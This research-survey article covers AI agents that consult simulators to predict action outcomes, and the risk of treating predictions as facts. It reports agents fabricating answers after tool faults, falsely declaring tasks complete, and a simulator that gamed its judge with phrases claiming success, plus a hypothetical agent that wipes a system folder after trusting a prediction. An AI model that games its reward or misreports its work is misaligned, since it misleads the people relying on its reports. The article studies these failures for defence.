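# Acting on Simulated Outcomes: The Risk of Unverified Predictions in AI Agent Planning

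## How an agent plans with predicted outcomes, and how a guess becomes a fact

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases or buying things on websites. Some of these actions are irreversible, meaning that neither the agent nor its owner can reasonably undo them, so trial and error is a bad way to learn what they do. Developers have therefore built agents that obtain a prediction of an action's outcome before acting and use it to plan.

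Predictions can be wrong, and a wrong one usually looks exactly like a real result, such as a few lines of terminal output, a web page, or a reply from a tool. Unless something marks it as a prediction, the agent can act as though the predicted event had happened.

### The agent loop

Most agents repeat the same cycle of observing, choosing an action and acting. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a shell command that prints a file. After a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating these steps until the model returns a final message.

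The model has no direct access to the machine. Its only input is the growing text of the prompt, which researchers call the history or the trajectory. In Codex, a tool's result enters the history as a small record containing a type that marks it as the output of a function call, an identifier that links it to the call, and the output as plain text. The model receives a real observation, meaning what the environment returned after an action ran in it, only in that form.

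A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a session grows too long, Codex replaces the conversation history with a shorter list of items that stands in for it.

### The simulator

A simulator is a model that predicts what an environment would return after an action. Papers also call it a world model, a term that Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, trace to work on reinforcement learning by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018. They write the simulator as a function:

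$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = M(o_{1:t},\, a_{1:t})$$

Here $o_{1:t}$ stands for all observations up to step $t$, and $a_{1:t}$ for all actions up to and including the candidate action $a_t$. The hat on $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ marks it as a predicted observation, made before the agent has executed $a_t$. If $M$ is a language model that writes its prediction as text, it is a language world model. A recent example is Qwen-AgentWorld, which covers seven kinds of digital environment.

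Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, write the real environment as $S_{t+1} = E(S_t, a_t)$, where $S_t$ is the actual state of the world at step $t$. The next state depends on everything that is true of the machine, including what the agent hasn't looked at. The function $M$ receives only the history of what the agent has looked at, so it has to fill in the rest with what is usually true.

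In a small example from Imgrund and colleagues, two simulators predicted the output of a command that reports the state of a network interface named eth0. Both predicted that the interface was up, but the test machine had no interface of that name. One simulator's printed reasoning referred to a "typical Linux/sandbox environment with networking".

An agent can use a simulator for lookahead, which means comparing the predicted outcomes of several candidate actions before choosing one. It can also build a rollout, in which it adds the predicted observation to the history, picks another action, requests the next prediction, and repeats these steps without acting in the real environment.

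### Three ways a prediction enters a plan

In the most explicit arrangement, the simulator is a separate tool. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the example of a web agent about to click "Purchase". The agent first asks the simulator to predict the next page. If that page shows an error or an unintended charge, the agent revises its plan before anything happens on the live site. Qian and colleagues describe an agent trapped in a room, which can try to break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent. It simulates both options. The simulation predicts that the door would hold and that the vent leads out, so the agent crawls through the vent. In both examples, the prediction is added to the context for the agent's next decision. The history also contains the request for the prediction, so at this stage there is still a record of where it came from.

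The agent's own model can also predict the outcomes. Chen and Chen (2026) describe the usual design in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*. The model writes a note on what would happen after each candidate action, then rates each action from 1 to 9 with the note in view, and the agent takes the highest-rated one. In their example from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent is at a garbage can where it has just seen the CD it needs. One candidate action is to go to that same garbage can, which would produce only the reply "Nothing happens." The model's note instead predicts that the agent will arrive and see the CD. With this note, the model rates the pointless move at 7.47, up from 6.82 without a note, and so prefers it to the best move, which is to pick up the CD. With the true observation in the note, the rating falls to 5.04. The model's note is wrong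 about executability, which is whether an action would take effect at all in the current state.

*Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) takes this design further. It trains one model both to propose moves and to generate images of the resulting states, and feeds each image back as input for the next move. Imagined and real observations "share the same interface", so the agent can keep planning while it waits for real feedback, and a real image can later replace an imagined one. But this also means that the form of an input no longer shows whether it is real or imagined.

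In the remaining route, the agent issues a command and carries on as if it had worked, without requesting a prediction. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) describes an agent that tries to open a door and plans its walk through the next room while the door is still shut. Even after the walk fails, the agent may keep assuming the door is open. The open door is a fabricated state, which is a false prediction about the environment that the agent treats as fact.

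Silent assumptions of this kind are common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that report a task as complete when the system's state shows it is not. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday applications, such reports made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that explicitly signal completion.

An agent can also assume that a tool's output is complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected faults into file reads, database queries and web requests over 2,100 runs with four agents. Depending on the agent, between 6% and 26% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. Truncated but plausible data, which carried no warning that anything was missing, led to fabrication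 in 38% of runs. When the operating system denied access with an explicit error, the agent fabricated an answer in 15% of runs and honestly reported failure in 78%.

An agent can also wrongly assume that an action failed. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. If the agent then tries again, it may perform the action twice.

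### One history for guesses and results

Qian and colleagues' account of the separate simulator shows most precisely where a guess can lose its mark. At each step their agent picks an action $a_t$ together with a place to apply it, $c_t$, which is either the real environment $E$ or the simulator $W$. The outcome then goes into the trajectory $T$. For a simulated action the paper's equations give

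$$T_{t+1} \leftarrow T_t \cup \{(a_t,\, S_{\text{pred}})\}$$

and for an executed one

$$T_{t+1} \leftarrow T_t \cup \{(a_t,\, S_{t+1})\}$$

Each rule adds an action-state pair to the trajectory. The subscript "pred" marks the predicted state for the paper's reader, but both rules add only a description of a state. The same paper's pseudocode instead stores a triple, $(c_t, a_t, S)$. The extra symbol is a source label that records whether the simulator predicted the observation or the environment returned it.

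An agent needs that symbol to distinguish predicted outcomes from observed ones. Suppose the history contains the entry "move the report to the archive folder; the report is in the archive folder". If the source is $W$, the report is still in its old place and the agent still has to move it. If the source is $E$, the agent has already moved the report, and repeating the move could fail or do harm. Without the label, the agent cannot tell which state the world is in or whether it has acted yet. It also cannot resolve conflicts between entries. If a later directory listing shows the report in its old place, either the earlier entry was a wrong prediction or somebody has moved the file back, and the two call for different responses. Read literally, the set notation even merges a correct prediction with its later confirmation, since both are the same pair.

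The equations probably use the short form only for convenience. Qian and colleagues' prompts use separate tags for simulation requests and real actions, and describe the simulator's output as "predictive, not authoritative", so an agent could work out the source of an entry from the words around it. For the agent tasks, their simulator was also a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. But under the same prompts, when the agent takes a real action, it must fill its observation field with the current situation and "any updates from simulations". In one sample answer, an agent controlling a robot arm notes that an earlier simulation identified a certain position as the red cube's. It infers the green cube's position from this, then sends the arm to the coordinates without mentioning the simulation again.

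If only the surrounding words mark a statement as a prediction, that mark is easy to lose. When a program condenses a long history, as Codex does, the summary might keep "the red cube is at this position" and drop "according to an earlier simulation". The guess would then read as a fact, although nobody decided to make it one. Bolin reports that Codex's newer method of condensing stores part of the result in encrypted form, so people may be unable to check afterwards whether this has happened.

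In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured how a false entry affects task completion. They separate the record, which is everything the agent sees, from the world it describes, since nothing forces the two to agree. In AppWorld, they froze a task just after a write to a database, then independently varied whether the record reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. Two models continued the task from that point. When the change was missing, they completed 28% of tasks after a report of success, compared with 45% after a report of failure. When the change was present, the success report raised completion from 38% to 49%. The researchers planted the false reports, so these figures measure the effect of a false entry but do not measure how often one arises. The two reports also differed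 in content, since only the failure report stated that no data had changed.

### The clean-up command

Imgrund and colleagues open their paper with an example of an agent working on a deployment script, part of which should delete leftover build files. The delete command finds these files through `GITHUB_WORKSPACE`, an environment variable (a named value that programs on a machine can look up). GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, normally sets this variable to the project's folder.

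The agent submits the command to the simulator before running it. The simulator predicts that the command will remove only old build files. That prediction depends on the variable pointing to the project folder, as it would on GitHub's service. The agent takes the prediction as confirmation that the command is safe and runs it. But the agent is on a development machine, where the variable has no value. Unix shells by default replace such a variable with nothing, so a path written as the variable followed by `/bin` becomes `/bin`, the system folder that holds basic programs. The command deletes the contents of that folder.

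The fabricated state in this story is "the variable points to the project", and it need not appear anywhere in the predicted observation. A deletion command typically prints nothing when it succeeds, so the predicted output and the real output after the disaster could both be a blank line. A source label would have marked the blank line as a guess but would not have shown what the guess depended on. Printing the variable's value would have exposed the problem at no risk.

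The case is hypothetical. When Imgrund and colleagues wrote, they knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on this kind of simulator. In the other two routes, which need no simulator, an agent can imagine the outcome itself or assume a value for the variable.

### How errors add up over a rollout

The clean-up command took one wrong prediction. In a rollout each prediction starts from the one before it, so there are more chances to go wrong and no reality in between to correct them. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$, and errors at different steps are independent of one another, the probability that a rollout of $t$ steps is correct throughout is

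$$(1 - e)^t$$

With a 5% error rate per step, this gives $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ for ten steps, so about 60% of ten-step rollouts are fully correct. At twenty steps, about 36% are. Even with a 1% error rate, only about 60% of fifty-step rollouts are fully correct.

Song and Cai give a more general version, in which each step has its own error rate, and warn that real errors may not be independent, because a wrong prediction can influence later ones. If errors aren't independent and each of ten steps goes wrong in 5% of rollouts, the share of rollouts with no errors could be as low as 50%, when no rollout has more than one error, or as high as 95%, when all the errors fall in the same rollouts. The formula $(1-e)^t$ is exact without assuming independence if $e$ is the chance of an error at a step given that every earlier step was right, and that chance stays constant.

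On that reading, the formula does not cover what happens after the first mistake. Pakhomov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models, including larger ones, did worse once the preceding text contained their own errors. A rollout may therefore well get worse after its first error. But some errors concern details that do not affect the plan, and a rollout with such an error can still lead to the right action.

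*Train An Imaginative Agent* found that its agent did worse at a maze task the longer it went without seeing the real maze. The agent succeeded 59% of the time when it saw the maze every three moves, 40% when it saw it every five, 21% when it saw it every ten, and 3% when it saw nothing real after the start. Wrong predictions accounted for a large part of the failures in the five-move setting, where success rose from 40% to 69% when the researchers replaced the imagined images with true ones. Bad choices of move could also explain part of the decline.

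### Four views of what should come before the action

Researchers and engineers have proposed different things to put between a prediction and an action. Some want the agent to simulate first, arguing that even an imperfect prediction catches mistakes the agent would otherwise make for real. Others want every prediction to carry a well-calibrated confidence level, meaning one that matches how often such predictions are right, so that the agent can hold back when the forecast is weak. Those who favour grounding want the agent to check a prediction against something it reads from, or runs in, a real system before it acts, or to use that result instead. Still others expect some false predictions to get past any check, so they want the owner to use permissions, backups and isolated copies to limit what a single wrong action can destroy.

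## The case for simulating an action before taking it

An agent with access to a bank account can't try many times and keep the best attempt, as a program that solves mathematics problems can. Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, point out that nobody would accept several payments on the grounds that one of them was correct. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, give the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. They argue that people avoid this mistake because they foresee losing the money.

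Real trials are also slow. In tree search, one way to plan on the web, an agent follows several paths through a site and goes back when one looks unpromising. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, timed this method on three copies of websites built for testing. Tree search took between 749 and 972 seconds per task, while an agent that picked its next action without searching took 68 to 88. To go back, the tree-search program reset the test site and replayed its earlier actions, but nobody can reset a live site such as Amazon after an agent has submitted an order.

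Supporters of simulation conclude that the agent should do its trying in a simulator. Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, go further and argue that an agent able to predict the environment's response can in principle do no worse than one that cannot. Decision theory has a standard result of this kind. If $U(a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and $s$ is what the simulator predicts for the candidates, then

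$$\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a) \mid s]\right] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The left side of the inequality is the best average result for an agent that sees the predictions before acting, and the right side is the best for one that doesn't. The inequality holds even for a bad simulator, because the agent can ignore its predictions. But it assumes that predictions take no time or resources and that the agent knows how often they are right. If an agent mistakes a prediction for an observation, the second assumption is false, and the agent is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well with predictions as without them.

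### From block puzzles to websites

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduced RAP, a method in which one language model acts as both the agent, proposing moves, and the simulator, predicting the state after each move. A search algorithm builds a tree of possible move sequences and focuses on the most promising branches. On Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a given order, RAP solved 64% of problems on average, while a model that only wrote out its reasoning step by step solved almost none. The whole search took place in text, so a false prediction could lead to nothing worse than a wrong answer.

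Chae and colleagues applied the idea to websites with an agent called WMA. They first tested whether existing language models could predict the result of an action on a web page. Given a page and an action, four models had to pick the true next page from two similar options. They were right 54.75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. In a second test, the models chose among ten candidate actions. GPT-4o picked the right one 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% when it also saw the true next page for each action. The 20-point gain is therefore how much perfect predictions improved GPT-4o's accuracy in this test.

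Since the models lacked this foresight, Chae and colleagues trained a separate simulator on recorded web sessions. It predicts only what an action would change on the page, such as an updated price. Another model then rates each predicted change, and the agent takes the action with the highest rating.

### WebDreamer, step by step

Gu and colleagues' system, WebDreamer, works in much the same way but can use a general-purpose language model as its simulator. At each step it goes through the following cycle:

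1. A language model looks at the current page and proposes several candidate actions. In one illustration these are clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a text box.
2. The model reviews its own list and drops the candidates that are not worth simulating.
3. The simulator writes a short description of what each remaining action would change. To look further ahead, it also imagines a next action and predicts the result of that.
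4. A scoring model judges whether each imagined outcome completes the task (1.0), is on track (0.5) or is wrong (0). WebDreamer averages these scores over several simulations of the same action.
5. The agent executes the action with the highest average, which in the illustration is "Electronics" at 0.8. It then reads the real page and starts again.

In symbols, where $o_t$ is the current page and $A'_t$ is the shortened list of candidates, the agent executes

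$$a_t = \arg\max_{a \in A'_t} \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a))$$

Step 5 limits the damage from a false prediction. WebDreamer discards its simulations after each action and starts the next cycle from a real page, so an error in one cycle does not carry into the next as it would in a long rollout. A false prediction can still lead to a wrong click, and if that click submits an order, the agent sees the real page only after the order has been placed.

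Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer on three sets of tasks, one on copied websites (VisualWebArena) and two on live websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks it completed with each simulator. They made Dreamer-7B, a small model, by training Qwen2-VL-7B on 3.1 million web interactions.

| Set of tasks | No simulator | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2-VL-72B | Dreamer-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
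| VisualWebArena | 17.6 | 17.2 | 21.0 | 21.9 | 23.6 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 26.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.0 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 20.2 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 24.0 | 25.0 |

With GPT-4o as the simulator, success rates rose on all three benchmarks. Tree search did slightly better than WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, at 26.2%, but took four to five times as long. The tests on live websites were small. The gains were eleven tasks out of 100 on Online-Mind2Web and five out of 104 on Mind2Web-Live.

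Simulating does not help by itself. On Mind2Web-Live, the agent did slightly worse with either of the two untrained Qwen models simulating outcomes than with no simulation. Gu and colleagues also removed the simulation step and had the scoring model rate the candidate actions directly, which gave only a small part of the gain. That comparison does not settle whether the accuracy of the predictions matters or whether any extra text about each action would help. A later placebo test of this style of planning addresses that question.

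WebDreamer did best when it predicted one step ahead, and its advantage shrank at two and three steps. Gu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model imagining next actions that suit the task but aren't available on the predicted page. Every candidate action then seems to help with the task, so the scores no longer separate good actions from bad ones.

All these figures measure task completion. Gu and colleagues argue for simulation on the grounds that some actions cannot be undone, but they did not count how many irreversible mistakes the agents made with and without it.

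### Simulating the purchase before making it

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) came closer to testing that claim. It used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which checking out ends the task, so the agent cannot correct a wrong purchase. Before checking out, the agent used a simulator to predict the outcome. It bought the item if the simulator predicted success and kept shopping otherwise. The researchers varied how many of these checks the agent could make.

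With up to ten checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.36% to 34.86%. Li and colleagues report this gain of 5.5 percentage points as 5.5% in the abstract of the published paper. Stronger models gained less. GPT-5 went from 51% to at most 53.77%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61% to at most 65%. More checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo rose from 17.73% to 33.33% with two checks but reached only 25.60% with up to fifty. Li and colleagues attribute this to repeated checks filling the history with material that changes the agent's behaviour, which makes the simulator's predictions less accurate.

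A short calculation shows why such a check can be worthwhile even with a mediocre simulator. Suppose a share $q$ of the purchases an agent proposes are wrong. The check catches a share $h$ of the wrong ones and needlessly blocks a share $f$ of the right ones. If a wrong purchase costs $L$ and a needless delay costs $C$, the check pays for itself when

$$q\,h\,L > (1-q)\,f\,C$$

If 10% of an agent's purchases would be wrong, a check that catches only half of them and blocks a fifth of the good ones is still worthwhile when a wrong purchase does more than 3.6 times as much harm as a delay. Wrongly buying a non-refundable ticket surely does. This may be the best argument for simulating first, and it does not require an accurate simulator. It assumes, however, that the errors the check misses would have happened anyway. If the agent would otherwise have looked more carefully or asked its owner,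 a false all-clear causes harm that the calculation leaves out. In Imgrund and colleagues' story of the clean-up command, the agent ran the command because the simulator had seemed to confirm that it was safe.

We cannot determine $h$ and $f$ from the WebShop results. Li and colleagues' success rate counts both wrong purchases and unfinished tasks as failures, so it does not show how many bad purchases the check prevented.

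The simulator was much less useful as a replacement for the whole shop. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o complete entire shopping sessions inside it, then replayed the actions in the real WebShop. Only 16.5% of the replayed sessions succeeded, which was 56% of the agent's success rate when it worked in the real shop from the start. The main difficulty was the search results, which are too varied to predict. When the researchers started each simulated session from real search results, the ratio rose to nearly 100%.

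Guo and colleagues trained one model to write tool calls and to predict whether each call would work. Before acting, the model drafts several calls, predicts the result of each, and submits the one it predicts is most likely to succeed. Reliability, measured as the chance that all 32 separate attempts at a request are correct, rose from 67% to 78% when the model chose each call from two drafts.

They also let the model refuse when none of its drafts looked good enough. With 64 drafts per request, it refused 13% of requests, and about 94.5% of the calls it did submit were correct. As the model improved during training, failed calls became rare in its data, and it ended up recognising fewer than half of the negative cases. This weakness may matter for actions where mistakes have serious consequences. Guo and colleagues say it made the model refuse too many good calls, but they also say the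 shortage of failed calls biased the model towards predicting success, which would more naturally let bad calls through.

### Simulating a whole plan

WebDreamer returns to the real page after every action. *MCP-Cosmos* (Ganapavarapu and Patel, 2026) instead lets the agent finish its plan before it takes any real action. The framework is for agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools.

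In the first phase, the agent builds a sequence of tool calls and simulated replies until it has a complete plan or reaches a limit. It may simulate several plans and choose one. In the second phase, it executes the chosen calls in order, using the parameters it set during planning. The design allows the agent to revise the plan if a real call fails, but Ganapavarapu and Patel did not test revision because of its cost.

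They compared these simulating agents with an ordinary agent that reads each real reply before choosing its next call, on 24 tasks that each required tools from two or three separate servers. With gpt-oss-120b as the planning model, the simulating agents scored 40.4 to 65.9 out of 100 for choosing parameters accurately, while the ordinary agent scored 31.3. All of the simulating agents' calls succeeded, compared with 77.7% of the ordinary agent's. But the simulating agents did less of what the user had asked, scoring 31.4 to 38.5 for task fulfilment, compared with 46.8 for the ordinary agent. With a stronger planner, Claude Sonnet 4.6, this gap widened. The ordinary agent scored 66.6 for task fulfilment and the simulating agents at most 51.0, and the ordinary agent also had the best overall score.

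The ordinary agent probably fulfils more because it can use the results of earlier calls in later ones. If the second call needs an ID that the first call returns, a plan written in advance can only contain an ID that the simulator invented. The scores fit this explanation, since every simulating agent did worse than the ordinary one at handling calls that depend on earlier calls.

Ganapavarapu and Patel argue instead that the usual scores reward finishing the task but don't measure what simulation is for, which is avoiding failed and unnecessary calls. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 planning, the ordinary agent made almost 30 calls per task, while the simulating agents made between one and eight. They propose adding a score that rewards successful calls and low numbers of calls. With it included, five of the six simulating agents score higher than the ordinary one. Oddly, however, the agent with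 the highest execution score made about one call per task and had the lowest overall score on the original measures.

Making fewer tool calls would be a real advantage if each call could do damage, but Ganapavarapu and Patel leave tools that write or destroy data to future work.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-AgentWorld in June 2026. Most earlier simulators were general language models given suitable instructions, or models adapted to one kind of environment. Qwen-AgentWorld learned to predict environments from an early stage of its training and covers seven: MCP tools, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For the last three, it predicts a text description of the screen.

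The team collected more than 10 million trajectories from real environments. Training had three stages:

- **Continual pre-training** taught the model how environments respond. It also covered subjects such as law and medicine, because simulating a hospital's computer system takes medical knowledge. Many tool replies merely repeat the request, so the team left most of that text out of what the model learned to predict.
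- **Supervised fine-tuning** used 7,094 selected examples to teach the model to reason about the next state before writing its prediction.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewarded good predictions. A language model acting as judge supplied nine tenths of the reward, scoring each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Programs that check for a definite right answer supplied the rest.

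On AgentWorldBench, the team's own test of simulators, the larger version scored 58.71 out of 100, narrowly ahead of GPT-5.4.

During training, the judge requires an exact match when the answer follows from information the simulator has been given, as with the result of a calculation. For things that were already on the machine, such as installed software or files the agent did not create, the prediction needs only the right format and a plausible value. This is a fair way to grade a model that has no access to the machine, but it rewards convincing guesses about hidden facts. The clean-up command went wrong because of a fact of this type.

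The model also learned to raise its score from the judge by inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. The team countered this with the checking programs and stricter judging. If left uncorrected, this behavior would be especially dangerous in a simulator that agents consult before acting, because the simulator would predict success whether or not the action would work.

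The team then tested whether learning to predict makes a model a better agent. They trained a smaller Qwen model using only the reinforcement learning stage, then ran it as an agent with no further training. The model had practised predicting single responses and had made no tool calls during training, yet its scores rose on all seven benchmarks, by 3.4 to 12.8 points. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its score rose from 33.25% to 39.55%.

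To find out why, the researchers searched the model's written reasoning on Terminal-Bench 2.0 for explicit predictions of what the environment would do next. The share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it. In one task, the model had to fix a mail server that rejected an address as unknown. The untrained version predicted that the server would apply its routing rules before checking whether the recipient existed, and it changed routing settings until time ran out. The trained version correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, so it added the address to the list of known recipients and passed the tests.

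The team regards this as direct evidence that better prediction caused the better scores. The evidence is suggestive, but they did not compare the model with one given the same amount of other training. Even after training, more than one in five of the model's explicit predictions were wrong.

### Practising in a simulator and acting on it

Much of the evidence for Qwen-AgentWorld comes from training, where a false prediction does far less harm than in live use. A false prediction in training wastes a step, and developers can test the finished agent in a real environment before anyone relies on it. When an agent consults a simulator about a live action, one false prediction can result in a lost file or payment. *DynaWeb* (2026) also uses simulation for training, with an agent learning from imagined sessions generated by a web simulator.

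Qwen-AgentWorld works well as a practice environment under certain conditions. Agents that practised in 4,000 simulated versions of OpenClaw, a platform for everyday digital tasks, improved by 4.3 and 7.1 points on two related benchmarks. With MCP tools, plain simulation brought no clear gain, and on one benchmark the score fell from 32.4 to 31.5. It rose to 36.1 only when the researchers gave the simulator a description of the environment's hidden state, such as the contents of databases, and instructions for responding at each turn. Developers can supply this information when they build a training exercise, but an agent on an unfamiliar machine usually doesn't have it, and would need the prediction less if it did.

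The team warns that simulating a real search engine risks "injecting fabricated but plausible-looking facts that the ...". They therefore made the practice worlds openly fictional, such as a 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars, so that the agent learns how to search but cannot mistake what it reads for knowledge of the real world. Early in training, an agent that practised this way reached 50.3% on a test of real web research, compared with 45.6% for one that practised with a live search engine. Fictional worlds do not help with a live decision, because the agent then needs to know what is true of the real system it is acting on.

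For future work, the team proposes a router that would decide, query by query, whether to use the simulator or the real environment, "balancing cost against fidelity". The choice is easy for a harmless query such as reading a file, because running it for real takes little effort and gives a certain answer. Simulating a payment or a deletion is meant to avoid trying it for real, so a router that weighed only cost and fidelity would miss the main consideration, which is the harm the real action could do. The router could instead look for a harmless query that answers the same question, such as printing the variable before running the delete command. If no such query exists, it would need to estimate how far to trust the simulator's answer.

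## The case for attaching uncertainty to every prediction

A router that chooses between a simulator and the real system needs an estimate of how reliable each prediction is. Some researchers want every prediction to include that estimate, whether or not a router uses it. They think an agent can plan safely with a prediction only if the prediction is labeled as an outcome that has not happened yet and includes a measure of how likely it is to be right.

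The idea predates language-model agents. It comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of how its actions change the world, then uses that model to plan or practise. If the model is flawed, the planner tends to choose actions that look good only because of the model's errors, so researchers built systems that track where the model is unreliable.

### How reinforcement learning dealt with unreliable models

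PILCO, which Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011, learns a spread of possible dynamics instead of a single best guess. Its model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that weighs all the smooth functions compatible with the data. These functions nearly coincide where PILCO has tried many similar actions and diverge where it has tried few, so the spread of predicted next states widens as data gets scarcer. PILCO feeds the whole spread after one step into the prediction for the next, so a ten-step forecast includes the uncertainty of all ten steps. It then looks for the control rule that performs best on average across the spread, which counts against rules that work only under one guess about the dynamics.

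Gaussian processes become slow as data accumulates. PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead uses an ensemble of neural networks, each trained on a different random sample of the same data. Each network predicts an average and a variance for the next state. The variance represents randomness in the world, while disagreement between networks indicates a lack of data. To evaluate a sequence of actions, PETS simulates many copies of the system, moves each copy forward with one of the networks, and averages the reward. It executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the real result and plans again. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) credits PETS with making uncertainty "an essential component of planning".

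MBPO, by Michael Janner and colleagues (2019), limits how many steps ahead the model predicts. Each rollout starts from a state the program has actually visited and stops after a few steps, sometimes only one, before errors can build up. The program then uses these short rollouts as extra training data.

MOReL, by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues (2020), learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything for real while it learns. It trains an ensemble of networks $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ and treats an action $a$ in state $s$ as unfamiliar if any two of them disagree by more than a set threshold:

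$$\max_{i,j}\; \lVert f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \rVert > \text{threshold}$$

When a practice session reaches a point where the networks disagree, it halts with a large penalty, so the program learns to avoid those points. The halt happens only in the simulation, but it keeps the finished program from relying on predictions made without supporting data.

Robotics researchers still work this way. *EMPIRIC* (2026) describes a planner that scores each plan against many sampled values of the unknown physical parameters and the current state. If the uncertainty is too great, the planner can choose an experiment that should reduce it.

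### What a single text leaves out

A language world model also computes a distribution over outcomes. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the formula

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid d, h_t, a_t)$$

where $d$ describes the environment, $h_t$ is the history and $a_t$ is the action. The symbol $\sim$ means that the program draws one text at random from everything the model considers possible. In a rollout, that text takes the place of an observation in the history, and the probabilities of the alternatives are gone. Suppose a simulator gives a 60% chance to a page confirming an order and a 40% chance to an error page. The agent receives one page or the other, complete in every detail, with no sign that it was nearly the other one.

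Even the full distribution would lack something that PETS's ensemble provides. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, explain this with a standard equation that splits uncertainty in two:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ ranges over different versions of a model that all fit the data, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the outcome and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average spread of each version's prediction, which represents randomness in the world. The last term measures how much the predictions differ between versions, which represents missing knowledge. For example, if every version gives a coin a 50% chance of heads, all the uncertainty is randomness.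 It is all missing knowledge if half the versions give heads a 100% chance and the other half give it 0%.

A deployed language model is a single version, so the last term is zero by construction, and ignorance can't be distinguished from chance. The difference matters a great deal for an agent because it can look up whether a variable has a value, but not the result of a future coin toss.

### Source labels

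Developers can repair part of this loss without estimating anything. When the simulator is a separate tool, the program that runs the agent records which calls went to the simulator and which went to the real system. It can therefore attach the source label itself, and the label will be correct even if the prediction is wrong. MCP-Cosmos, by Ganapavarapu and Patel, does something similar by collecting simulated observations in a separate trajectory.

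A label takes up a few characters. It should be stored in a fixed field that the program copies when it condenses a long history, so that the label isn't lost. The main weakness of labels is that they can only be attached to predictions the agent has recorded. An agent that tries to walk through a door it never opened has not recorded that the door is open, so there is nothing to label.

A confidence estimate is a different kind of safeguard because it is a claim about the world and can be false. It also cannot replace the label. A simulator may be rightly 99% confident that a command will move a report into the archive folder, but the command has not run yet. An agent that sees the 99% but not the label may assume the report has already moved and never run the command.

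An estimate also does nothing unless some part of the system acts on it. *D-World* (2026) describes a robot planner that estimates how likely each short series of movements is to work on the real robot. The system records this estimate and passes it to another component, but does not use it to decide whether the robot moves.

### Estimating confidence in a text

Language models compute a probability for each token, or small piece of text, they produce, so the most direct estimate of uncertainty uses the probability of the whole text. But many texts mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which split the probability of a single answer. Longer texts also get lower probabilities simply because they are longer. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by having its simulator name the type of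 outcome in its first token and using only that token's probability. This requires access to the probabilities, which many proprietary models do not expose, as *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) points out.

Token probabilities miss some errors because a model can give a high probability to an answer that is true of most machines but wrong for the one in question. For example, the simulators that reported a working network interface named eth0, on a machine that had none, were describing a typical Linux machine.

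Anyone who can query a model can ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. If they differ in meaning, the answers are probably unreliable. Comparing predicted outcomes is harder than comparing quiz answers, because two outputs can differ by one character in a file path and have very different consequences.

The greater weakness is that all the samples come from one model. PETS's networks differ in what they learned, whereas repeated samples differ only in the random choice of words. If a simulator's predictions always rest on the assumption that a script is running on GitHub's service, all ten samples will share that assumption, and their agreement will look like evidence that the predictions are correct.

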